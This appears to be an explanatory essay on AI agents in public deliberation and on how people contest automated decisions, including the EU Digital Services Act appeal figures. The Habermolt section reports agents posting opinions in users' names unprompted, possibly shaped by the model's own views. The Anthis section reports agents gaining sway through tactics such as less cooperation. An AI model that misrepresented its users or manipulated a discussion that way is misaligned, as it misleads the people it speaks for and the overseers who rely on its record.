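All these objections compare the AI with people who discuss a question carefully and listen to each other. A real council meeting may consist of a dozen regulars on a weekday evening, while parents of small children stay at home. Caputo describes a larger case, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 public comments. In major cases of this kind, most comments are form letters, and agencies give priority to comments from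 organisations that might sue.

People are also biased. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from a majority that benefits from this bias. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build the same bias into software. But he thinks the possible gains in fairness count against simply resisting such systems.

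Heidari and Mohseni concede that human judgement can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. They conclude that more people should take part in important decisions, and that AI can make many routine ones. They also welcome AI that collects people's preferences and proposes what to study, on certain conditions. People must set the standards for judging its proposals, be able to explain why they accept a proposal, keep real power to reject one, and do so openly when they overrule the AI. Under these conditions, the council could use the AI's advice about the sports ground, but the councillors would have to defend the decision in their own words.

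Deferring to experts is also normal. Few patients could check a diagnosis, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when people rely on a human expert, somebody in the community still understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them to account. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) similarly argues that people usually hand over only part of a decision to a doctor or lawyer and can challenge the advice, but a chatbot may give one answer for which nobody is responsible. This problem comes partly from the arrangements around chatbots, and the law could correct some of it by making companies liable for their chatbots' advice.

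Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno define "AI delegation" as using an AI's answer in an important decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common this is, and that its effects depend on what people would have done otherwise. Someone who can't afford a lawyer and has nobody to ask may think a problem through better with a chatbot than without one. But when many people consult the same system, their decisions may become more alike. If everyone in a town asks the same AI, it is less likely that any of them will notice what the AI missed.

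### How Habermolt deliberates for its users

If the trouble with deliberation is that it takes too much time and leaves people out, AI might do part of the work without having the final say. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. An agent here is a program, built on a language model, that acts for one person. It works as follows:

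1. The agent interviews its user and writes down what it considers worth keeping. This memory is a plain text document that the agent uses in every discussion.
2. At intervals that the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes a short opinion in the user's name without asking first. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews the user on that topic beforehand.
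3. The agent can read everyone's opinions. If it thinks an important position is missing, it can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
4. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner.
5. Discussions have no fixed end. When someone proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider, and works out the winner again.

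The voting rule compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five agents discuss the sports ground. Two rank "keep it" first, "lease it" second and "sell it" last. Two others rank them in reverse, and the fifth puts "lease it" first. Leasing beats both keeping and selling by three to two, so it wins even though only one agent ranked it first.

Users can inspect and correct everything their agent has done. On a revision page, they can see the opinion the agent submitted and edit it, withdraw it, or tell the agent to rewrite it. They can also change the agent's memory, rankings and proposed statements, and the site then recalculates the result. Because few people would check without a reminder, the site sends a weekly email about one of the agent's recent actions, with a link to the revision page. Another AI model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user.

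At the time of Low and colleagues' report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but there are signs that the agents didn't capture their users' views very well. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same four words. Unprompted opinions had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own view of a topic was influencing the opinions, though they had only 33 from topic interviews.

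When a user corrects the agent's memory, the correction also affects only what the agent writes from then on. The opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they were. The user has to find and change each of them, and a more active agent leaves more to find. The site also has no way to distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change of mind, so Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which it is.

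They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' positions, but these were too vague to act on. Two AI models judged the statements using the agents' opinions and stored profiles. "Representative" therefore means that a statement matched the agents' record of their users, and errors in that record could carry over into the statement.

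### Speaking for oneself or through an agent

Habermolt's users are usually absent while their agents deliberate. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested what people think of this kind of representation when they can compare it with speaking for themselves. In their study, 746 Americans helped to divide a budget between four priorities on a topic in AI safety. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

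- Direct discussion: the person debated with four AI agents that played members of the public, while another AI drafted the budget.
- Pluralistic agents: an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a discussion of the same kind.
- Single AI: one AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using four mock interviews as well.

When people compared the three processes, they gave direct discussion an average of 7.6 out of 10, their agent representatives 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They rated the first two about equally fair. The representatives closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a longer satisfaction questionnaire, but only a little over half of it when people compared the three processes. In the "direct discussion", people talked to machines, so the study can't show how they would rate an agent after a real debate with their neighbours.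 Anthis and colleagues also asked participants to imagine a discussion with other humans, and the participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to an agent.

Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but how accurate they found it explained almost none of the variation in their preference for speaking themselves. One person wrote of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". Others found it hard to keep up with the AI debaters and were glad to have a representative. The result fits the view that people can reasonably want a part in a decision even when someone else would state their opinion correctly, though a preference isn't a moral argument, and some people may just have enjoyed debating.

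Participants also changed their own budgets a little more when they took part in the discussion directly, by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a change of mind, because people seldom give the same figures twice.

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, to find out what gives an agent influence. Agents pulled the final budget further towards their person's wishes when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state the figures they wanted. Speaking later also helped, and some language models had more influence than others. Whether an agent argued logically or relied on personal stories made no detectable difference. If Joan's council used such a system, a resident who knew how to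 instruct an agent could gain an advantage over one who didn't, without having a better case. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people contribute, not to replace people.

The two systems let people take part in different ways. Habermolt's users supply their views and can correct the record, but they may not know about most of the discussions their agent joins for them. Anthis and colleagues' participants gave an interview on the topic itself and commented during the discussion, though they could not answer an objection themselves. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences as well as count them, and that Habermolt leaves most of this to the agents. For example, Joan does not hear a good argument for selling the sports ground when it is made to her agent.

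An agent could bring such arguments back to its user. Low and colleagues suggest interviewing users to find gaps and contradictions in what they have said before. Joan's agent could go further and report the best objection it had met, perhaps from her brother's agent, and ask whether she still wanted to keep the reason it challenged. She would then be deliberating again, which would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save her.

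## What does a person need in order to contest an AI decision?

Suppose that, while Joan is deciding about the sports ground, she starts a newsletter on council business. She applies to the social network for "trusted local source" status, which would make its ranking system show her posts to more people in town. The network's software estimates each applicant's chance of reporting accurately over the next year and accepts those with at least 70%. It estimates 62% for Joan's newsletter and rejects her application. The refusal affects what people in town read, but unlike a low rank in a feed, it is a single decision about a named applicant.

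Joan could want to know three different things about it:

- Why did the software refuse her? An explanation might be that her newsletter is only four months old and that fact-checkers found nine errors in it.
- What should she change before applying again? This is recourse, which takes the decision as correct. She might publish for eight more months without an error.
- Was the decision wrong? This is contestation. Joan might discover that seven of the nine errors appeared in another town's newsletter with the same name.

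Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse assumes a cooperative company whose advice the applicant can trust. Contestation is adversarial, because a company that admits a mistake may lose trust or face legal claims.

Following good advice about recourse can even leave a mistake undiscovered. If Joan publishes for eight more months and gets in, the network never learns that it mixed up two newsletters. Or suppose the software would accept her if she wrote less about the council. Knowing this would be useful, but acting on it would leave her readers less informed about the council. To contest the decision, she would argue that a newsletter's subject shouldn't count against it.

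### The parts of a usable challenge

A bare right to complain achieves little. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model procedure in which people receive notice of the decision and of their right to contest it, an explanation, a way to start a challenge, and a review. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds published timelines and remedies that correct the rules as well as the outcome. For Joan's newsletter, a complete procedure would have these parts:

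1. Notice: the network tells Joan that its software has refused her and how she can challenge this.
2. Stated grounds: it mentions the four months and the nine errors, instead of saying that she "did not meet our standards".
3. Access to evidence: it gives her the list of errors and the articles they came from.
4. A chance to answer: she can reply that seven of the articles aren't hers, and someone has to respond to that point.
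5. An independent reviewer: someone with no stake in the first decision looks at it again and has the power to reverse it.
6. A deadline: the review ends before the council votes on the sale, because acceptance afterwards would be worth much less.
7. A remedy: if Joan is right, the network accepts her newsletter and corrects its record.
8. Correction of the system: if the software has confused other newsletters too, engineers fix the fault and recheck old refusals.

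A challenge can fail at any of these points. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a credit bureau that acknowledges an error but doesn't update the record. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) warn in *Contestable AI by Design* that a human reviewer at the end of an automated process may be no safeguard if they can use only the information the software gave them. Joan's reviewer would need to open the seven articles, not just look at the number nine.

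The law can fix these details in advance or leave them open. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* cites the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who distinguish contestation rules, which spell out matters such as notice and deadlines, from contestation standards, which only establish a right to contest. Either kind may also specify what counts as a wrong decision. If the law set only a standard and specified no grounds, the network might choose Joan's reviewer, her deadline and the test her appeal has to meet. The article also argues that the system's operator should bear the burden of proof, so the network would have to show that the nine errors were hers.

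### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. For example, the network would have accepted Joan's newsletter if it had been a year old. A program typically produces such an explanation by searching for the smallest change to the application that reverses the decision. It can do this by observing the model's results, so the company doesn't have to reveal how the model works. According to Huang and Grote, the researchers who popularized the method in 2017 also expected it to help people contest decisions. Two papers from 2026 examine that claim, and both find that counterfactual explanations are not enough.

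Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, assume, in the claim's favor, that people's sense of what is reasonable is correct. Suppose the program tells Joan that the same newsletter with eight errors would have been accepted. She objects that two such similar newsletters deserve the same answer. If she is right, one of the two answers is wrong, but the wrong one may be the hypothetical acceptance rather than the actual refusal. Most models make some mistakes, so finding one in a case similar to Joan's gives the network little reason to reverse its decision about her.

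Three other kinds of evidence, they argue, can justify a reversal by the company's own standards:

- Wrong information: Joan proves that seven of the errors aren't hers, and the software gives the corrected application 75%.
- Overlooked information: a retired newspaper editor checks every issue, but the application form had no place to say so.
- Disagreement between equally good models: engineers train ten models on the same data, varying only details such as the random numbers they start from. Six refuse Joan and four accept her.

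In the last case, at least four of the ten models are wrong about Joan, whichever answer is right. This shows that her result depended partly on luck, but not that she should have been accepted, so it supports a fresh review more than an automatic reversal. The case for considering overlooked information is stronger, because Freiesleben and colleagues prove that adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. They also argue that EU data protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds.

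Huang and Grote think that a counterfactual can support a challenge when it concerns something that should never have counted. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help his challenge, but he would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and was irrelevant to the work. The counterfactual "Had you been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own.

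The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Huang and Grote ask whether the evidence is strong enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is strong enough to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside discrimination and other ethical objections, the cases where Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful.

Even then, the person has to receive the right counterfactual. Many can be true at once, and a company can choose one that seems harmless. It could tell Joan that her newsletter was too new and leave out that an equally new newsletter about gardening would have been accepted. Checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten characteristics that might matter, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

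Counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find simple errors in the data. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date. A counterfactual would reveal the error only by luck, whereas the bank could just show her the record.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows which questions are worth asking. This would make it harder for the company to choose which answers people see. But the number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with unlimited questions might be able to copy the model or uncover private information. Case workers also cost money.

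### The right to test a system

Stewart similarly proposes evidentiary rights that would let people verify the information used about them, compare their treatment with other people's, and test whether changes to their application alter the result. The argument draws on 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases. Those without access succeeded in one of 11, a dispute over benefits in California that public outcry settled.

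One successful challenge was against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software screened out older applicants. The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law could compare results across many applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a man challenged the use of a secret risk score in his sentencing. By Stewart's account, he lost because he could neither verify the score nor compare his treatment with that of similar defendants. The four cases in which people received a detailed explanation but no access to the evidence also failed.

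These numbers can't show that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers may turn down clients whose claims they can't prove, and that a strong claim may be what persuades a judge to grant access. One researcher classified every case, sometimes inconsistently. The article's text describes three failed cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having had access to evidence, but its list of cases records them as having had none. The same list attributes two defeats in cases against Uber to arbitration agreements, so being kept out of court may have mattered more to those claimants than a lack of evidence. Stewart also makes a better argument for evidentiary rights, based on fairness, that people can't show a decision is wrong if they have no means of checking it.

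Stewart proposes a right to test the version of the system that made an adverse decision. Within 30 days of the decision, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered applications. If a change that shouldn't matter makes a large difference, the organisation would have to justify that difference on appeal. In an invented example, hiring software gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. Joan could replace her articles about the council with articles about gardening and see whether 62% became 74%.

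A company could cheat by making its software behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart therefore wants regulators to run their own unannounced tests.

The right would be weakest for the systems that do most to shape beliefs. People would get full access for decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and limited access for content moderation. Stewart considers the effects of recommendations less serious and easier to reverse, so companies would only publish overall figures for them. The one-way effect in the experiment on X gives some reason to doubt that these effects are easy to reverse. It is also unclear which category Joan's application would belong to, because the decision is about one applicant but changes what thousands of people see.

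Evidence may not be enough to win a case against a platform. All six platform cases in Stewart's collection failed, although Stewart classes them as having had full access. The main reason given is Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

### Asking for an exception

Sometimes the facts are right, the software has applied the rule properly, and the result still seems unreasonable. Suppose the network only accepts newsletters that are at least six months old. Joan's is four months old, so there is no mistake for her to correct. She wants the network to make an exception because the council votes in three weeks and hers is the only publication following the sale.

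*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "negotiability" for people's ability to get a decision-maker to go beyond its formal criteria. The idea came out of five workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In three-hour sessions, participants discussed stroke diagnosis, the screening of job applicants, credit scores and law enforcement. For each scenario, they chose between more accurate systems and systems that offered more explanation, appeal or oversight.

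Participants often wanted explanations as a basis for appeals, or to learn how to do better next time. Some saw no need for an explanation when the facts were clear, such as when a camera catches a driver running a red light. They were more worried about circumstances that are hard to capture on a form, such as how much pain a patient is in or whether an applicant would suit a team. Many thought AI could apply strict criteria well but couldn't judge these things. One German participant added that if every employer used the same system, sending a thousand applications would make no difference, whereas today different institutions may apply different criteria.

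The workshops were small and the scenarios hypothetical, so they show what some people care about but not how common these views are. They also predate chatbots that can discuss almost any circumstance in ordinary language. A current system could identify the point of Joan's letter about the vote, but someone would still have to allow it to depart from the six-month rule and decide how far.

In a negotiation, Joan can therefore accept the network's rule and argue that her case deserves different treatment, whereas in an appeal she argues that the network broke or misapplied the rule. Her evidence about the retired editor falls somewhere between the two, because it uses information outside the form to address what the form was meant to determine, which is whether her newsletter will be accurate.

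Exceptions can be unfair because they tend to go to people who are confident, articulate or well connected. A newsletter run by someone less persuasive might follow the same sale and have to wait the full six months. The network could reduce this unfairness by recording the reason for each exception and offering the same treatment to anyone in the same position, which would gradually turn the exception into a new rule.

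### Contesting the reasons one by one

Researchers in computational argumentation treat a dispute as a set of claims that support or attack one another, and use a program to work out which claims survive. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to appeals. The organisation defends its decision, the affected person objects, and they take turns until one of them can't give a strong enough reply. The person might object that the facts are wrong, that the organisation applied the wrong rule, or that it accepted someone else with the same characteristics.

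In one example, an organisation tells an applicant that he can't have a youth loan because he is over 18. He replies that he qualifies because he is under 25 and unemployed. The organisation can rebut this with an identity card showing that he is 26. Claims based on recorded facts are usually the strongest and bare assertions the weakest, though people can dispute the records too.

One rule is enough to work out Joan's case: a claim stands unless another standing claim attacks it. Suppose the network will refuse her only if its claim about the nine errors stands.

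| New claim | Claims now standing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Network: fact-checkers found nine errors in this newsletter | A | Refuse |
| B. Joan: seven were in another newsletter with the same name (attacks A) | B | Accept |
| C. Network: the two newsletters have the same owner, so all nine count (attacks B) | A and C | Refuse |
| D. Joan: the company register shows different owners (attacks C) | B and D | Accept |

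Joan's claim D defeats claim C, leaving no undefeated claim against B. B then defeats A again, so the refusal loses its support. If the network has no answer to D, Joan wins her appeal. The network could still raise a new objection, such as the newsletter's age, so a fair procedure would require it to give all its grounds at the start.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes building systems that make decisions this way from the beginning. A language model would write the claims and link each one to its source, and a separate program with fixed rules would determine the outcome. For example, the system might recommend a medicine because it treats the patient's condition. If a doctor adds that the patient has another condition that makes the medicine unsafe, the recommendation changes.

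This gives the doctor more control than a counterfactual explanation does, because changing the reasons changes the decision. With an ordinary model, the organisation might present reasons that had little to do with how the software reached its result. Dignum and colleagues' approach can still help in that case, because it tests whether the decision is justified, regardless of how it was made. They point out that "we considered your age" may explain why a loan was refused without justifying the refusal, whereas a published rule that borrowers must repay before they retire might do both.

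Alfrink and colleagues report a more basic objection, that a machine can explain how it reached a decision but can't have a meaningful exchange about why the decision is right. The table partly avoids this problem because the program only keeps track of the claims, and people can still decide whether the company register is good evidence and whether errors should count at all. In practice, the network's language model, like the AI in the persuasion experiments, could make claims faster than Joan could check them. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that checking and correcting a system's arguments may take people longer than working without the system.

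### Designing systems that people can contest

Everything so far begins with a decision that has already gone against someone. Alfrink and colleagues want people to be able to challenge an AI system throughout its life, including while developers are still building it. Their framework brings together proposals from research published between 2016 and 2021. It has five features that a system should have:

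- Built-in safeguards, such as a second system, run by an outside body, that sends cases to a person when it disagrees with the first.
- Controls that let people correct or override a decision, or add information about the circumstances.
- Explanations that cover the organisation's rules and reasons as well as the software.
- A way to request human review and intervention.
- Tools and documents that let outsiders examine the system as a whole.

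The framework also has six practices for the people who develop and run the system: anticipating harm before building anything, debating design choices with the people affected, checking quality during development, checking it again after release, training users in the system's limits, and accepting oversight by third parties.

The debate over design choices would help Joan most. Before the network trained its software, it could have asked local publishers what makes a source trustworthy. They might have said that small newsletters often share names, or that publications that investigate councils attract more complaints about errors. Otherwise, Joan could raise these points only in an appeal about her own newsletter, after the network had applied its definition of trust to every town. Alfrink and colleagues warn against empty consultation, or "participation theater", and recommend a continuing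 debate in which participants can recognise and deal with differences in power.

The framework combines other people's proposals and is presented as preliminary and in need of testing. It doesn't show which features matter most or how many wrong decisions each would prevent.

### A value in itself, or a way to catch mistakes?

Scholars disagree about why people should be able to contest decisions. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* notes that some value contestation in itself, as part of a democratic society, but most value it as a means to other things, such as justice and autonomy. The reason for valuing it affects what could replace it. If the purpose is to catch mistakes, and expert audits caught more than appeals did, a company could reasonably spend its money on audits instead. But if people have a right to an answer from those who hold power over them, an audit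 they take no part in can't provide that answer.

Abiri argues that even a system that performs well needs a credible way to have its decisions reviewed, because people also judge whether those in charge have the right to decide. Social media let far more people speak in public, yet it still caused a crisis of trust over who sets the rules. On this view, contestability is a means to legitimacy, meaning people's belief that power is used rightfully. That belief can be mistaken, and a company might win trust with an impressive procedure that seldom changes a decision. Abiri also recognises that fair appeals can make content moderation more acceptable without justifying how much power a private company has over public debate.

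The two views also depend on each other more than the dispute suggests. People who value contestation for itself still need it to be able to correct mistakes, because a hearing that could never change the result would be a pretence. Joan also has reason to want more than accuracy. On Oshana's account, autonomy requires some security against arbitrary power, so Joan is better off if the network has to answer to her, even in years when its decisions happen to be right.

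### Who can afford to complain?

Appeals take time, confidence and often expert help, so the people most hurt by a wrong decision may be the least able to appeal. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that appeal procedures can shift the burden onto individuals. Access to evidence was similarly unequal in Stewart's cases. Government agencies had it in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with private lawyers, or none, had it in 23 of 32. A right to submit 50 test applications would be more useful to someone who knows what to test, so Stewart also proposes publicly funded testing services and standard sets of tests.

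Another reply is to let people complain together. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that groups could request explanations jointly, organisations could act for people who can't do so themselves, and publishers of appeal decisions could help people compare their treatment and find others in the same position. If Joan complains alone, the confusion between two newsletters looks like a slip, but a dozen editors who find that the software has confused them with namesakes have evidence of a fault in the system. The age discrimination at iTutorGroup came to light in much the same way, through a comparison of many applicants.

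A group can also question a rule that an individual appeal would have to accept, such as the six-month minimum. But the group's interests may differ from Joan's. An association of publishers might agree to a better rule for future applicants and leave her refusal in place, or decline her case because the council is one of its advertisers. People also can't join a group unless they know that a decision has affected them. Joan's refusal also affected the residents who would have read her newsletter, but the network didn't notify them.

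## What happens when users appeal against a platform's decision?

In the European Union, Joan could contest the removal of her angry post more easily than the refusal of her newsletter. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers cases where a platform removes or demotes a user's posts, or suspends their account, for breaking the law or the platform's own rules. The platform must explain the decision, consider a complaint and cooperate with an independent reviewer.

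### From removal to court

The text published by the Council of the EU provides for four stages. If the network removed Joan's post about the councillor as harassment, they would be:

1. Statement of reasons (Article 17): the network must tell Joan what it has done to her post, which rule it thinks she broke and why, and how she can challenge the decision. It must also tell her if software found the post or played a part in the decision.
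2. Internal complaint (Article 20): she has at least six months to complain to the network, free of charge. The network can't leave the answer to software alone, and it must reverse its decision if she gives sufficient grounds.
3. Independent dispute body (Article 21): she can choose any body that a national regulator has certified for her kind of dispute. It should decide within 90 days, or within 180 if the case is highly complex.
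4. Court: she can sue under national law.

Joan can skip the internal complaint and can go to court at any time. People who report posts have the same rights, so if the network had left Joan's post up, the councillor could have appealed.

A dispute body's decision doesn't bind either side. The platform only has to engage with the body "in good faith", and the law firm Freshfields says it is still largely unclear what this means in practice. Only a court can force the platform to restore a post.

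Using a dispute body costs Joan nothing or a nominal fee. If she wins, the network pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she owes the network nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. According to Freshfields, the bodies typically charge only the platforms, whoever wins. Since users choose the body, one with a reputation for siding with them could attract more cases and more fees. To prevent this, the DSA caps the fees at the body's costs and forbids tying its members' pay to the outcome. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine certified bodies, which cover different platforms, subjects and languages.

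Article 17 also covers demotion, including "shadow banning", in which a platform hides someone's posts without telling them. If the network had demoted Joan's post for breaking its rules, it would have had to tell her. But Article 17 doesn't apply to the newspaper's story about the sports ground, which ranked low only because the software predicted that Joan wouldn't react to it. The DSA's separate rules on ordinary ranking don't require platforms to give reasons for each post.

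Users do not often appeal against demotions. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists about 10.2 million demotions in the EU in the first half of 2025 and about 427,000 complaints about demotions, equal to about 4% of the number of demotions. Meta lifted 59% of the contested demotions for violent or graphic content, but under 5% of those for misinformation that fact-checkers had identified.

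### How often platforms reverse their decisions

Users get far more decisions corrected through internal complaints than through the dispute bodies. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The process can also be quick, as Meta decided half of all complaints on Facebook and Instagram within 0.9 hours.

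It is tempting to conclude that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. Facebook's figures for the EU in the first half of 2025 show why this doesn't follow:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Share of complaints that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,000 | 41,000 | 39,000 | 94% |
| Adult nudity | 2,884,000 | 396,000 | 218,000 | 55% |
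| Bullying and harassment | 1,356,000 | 312,000 | 54,000 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 197,000 | 23,000 | 12% |
| All removals | 23,800,000 | 2,254,000 | 786,000 | 35% |

Nearly every complaint about a cybersecurity removal succeeded, but users complained about fewer than 3% of those removals. Perhaps the people who spread malicious links didn't complain, and most complaints came from users who had posted something harmless. Users complained about a much larger share of harassment removals, and most of those complaints failed. Joan's chances would therefore have been about one in six, worse than the overall figure suggests.

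The share of successful complaints describes only the decisions that people contested, and Facebook users contested about one removal in ten. Suppose Facebook was wrong to remove every post it restored and right to remove every post for which it rejected a complaint. Its error rate was then 3.3% if all the uncontested removals were correct, about 12% if one in ten of them was wrong, and 35% if they were wrong as often as the contested ones. Appeal figures aren't enough to determine which rate is closest to the truth. Even the 3.3% is approximate, because some complaints concerned posts that Facebook had removed before the period began.

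People who know they broke a rule have little reason to appeal, so contested decisions are likely to include a higher share of mistakes than the rest. Nearly half of Facebook's removals were for spam, and few spammers appeal. But some people with good grounds for an appeal give up or never notice that their post was removed, and reviewers sometimes uphold a mistaken decision.

Meta measures accuracy by the share of automated decisions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. The company similarly warns that some restored posts did break the rules and that some errors are never corrected. The share also depends on what the company counts. For ordinary Facebook posts in the EU's languages, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese.

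Selection can also explain why two figures for TikTok seem to contradict each other. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body in Dublin, reviewed 83 TikTok removals over a year that partly overlapped with that period and overturned 49% of them. If 0.8% of the 27.8 million removals were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed over 220,000 pieces of content in six months, more than enough to account for the removals that the Appeals Centre overturned.

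To measure the error rate, independent checkers would have to examine a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody contested. Meta audits random samples internally, but outsiders can't check a platform's accuracy unless they can draw a sample themselves.

### Independent review without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its remit and contained enough information. It made over 10,200 decisions, taking 65 days on average. Where it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time.

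The appeals body reviewed the content in fewer than 3,000 cases. It asks the platform for the disputed post, and if the platform doesn't supply it within 30 days, the body may rule for the user by default. Default decisions made up 72% of its decisions. Counting them as victories would give users a success rate of 88%, but a default decision doesn't establish whether the post broke the rules, and the platform can ignore it.

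The problem is worst for people who have lost their accounts:

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get an account back | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% |
| To get a post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| To have someone else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

If a post is still online, the Appeals Centre can view it through a link. Once a platform has removed a post or closed an account, the Centre usually depends on the platform for the evidence. As a result, a user who may have lost years of photographs, contacts or income has less chance of a real review than someone who objects to a stranger's comment.

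According to Appeals Centre Europe, the platforms give different reasons for not supplying content. Some say they can't find it, even though the user has provided the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed would be enough. Others argue that a suspension for repeatedly sharing possibly harmful content falls outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes. Some platforms send only the short description from the user's profile. The problem may be partly technical. Eder, Russo and colleagues point out in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms keep their moderation records in separate internal systems, which makes it hard to put together the history of one decision.

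By August 2025, YouTube had sent the Appeals Centre no content, and the Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. Columbia Gorge News reported YouTube's response that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for YouTube to share users' data, and that YouTube had its own appeals system. The privacy concern is reasonable, since a dispute can involve private material or other people's data. The two later agreed on how to share data, and YouTube began to send content. YouTube still maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments.

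Google, which owns YouTube, has also argued that removing content would hardly ever affect a person as seriously as losing a state benefit, for example, and that users can appeal anyway. It made this argument to the EU's data protection board in its *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025). Google may be right about the stakes for most single posts. But its argument also depends on how well appeals work, and an appeal does little for users if the reviewer never sees the post.

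### Rulings that platforms can ignore

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, tracks what platforms do after it rules. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta did so in only about 13%. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software and advice to platforms, so they all have a stake in the system.

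These percentages also include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and there was nothing to change. People who complained got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. The gap between companies under the same law suggests that a company's willingness to cooperate matters a good deal, though the companies may also have faced different kinds of complaint.

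Some platforms settle before there is a ruling. The dispute body User Rights sends them the user's explanation at the start and invites them to reconsider, and 35.8% of its completed cases were settled this way. One platform settled more than half of its cases at this stage, while another settled about 2%. An early settlement is probably the best result a dispute body can offer users, because it is quicker than a ruling and the platform has already agreed to act.

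HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, tested the system between April 2024 and July 2025. It reported illegal content to very large platforms, complained when they rejected its reports, and took disputes to the independent bodies. It found serious deficiencies in how the platforms apply the rules.

Hughes (2026), the head of Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that dispute bodies' decisions can be useful without being binding, because they make platforms reconsider and together reveal recurring faults. The DSA requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create for society, and lists carrying out these decisions as one way to do so. A regulator could therefore treat a platform's refusals as evidence against it, even though no single refusal breaks the law.

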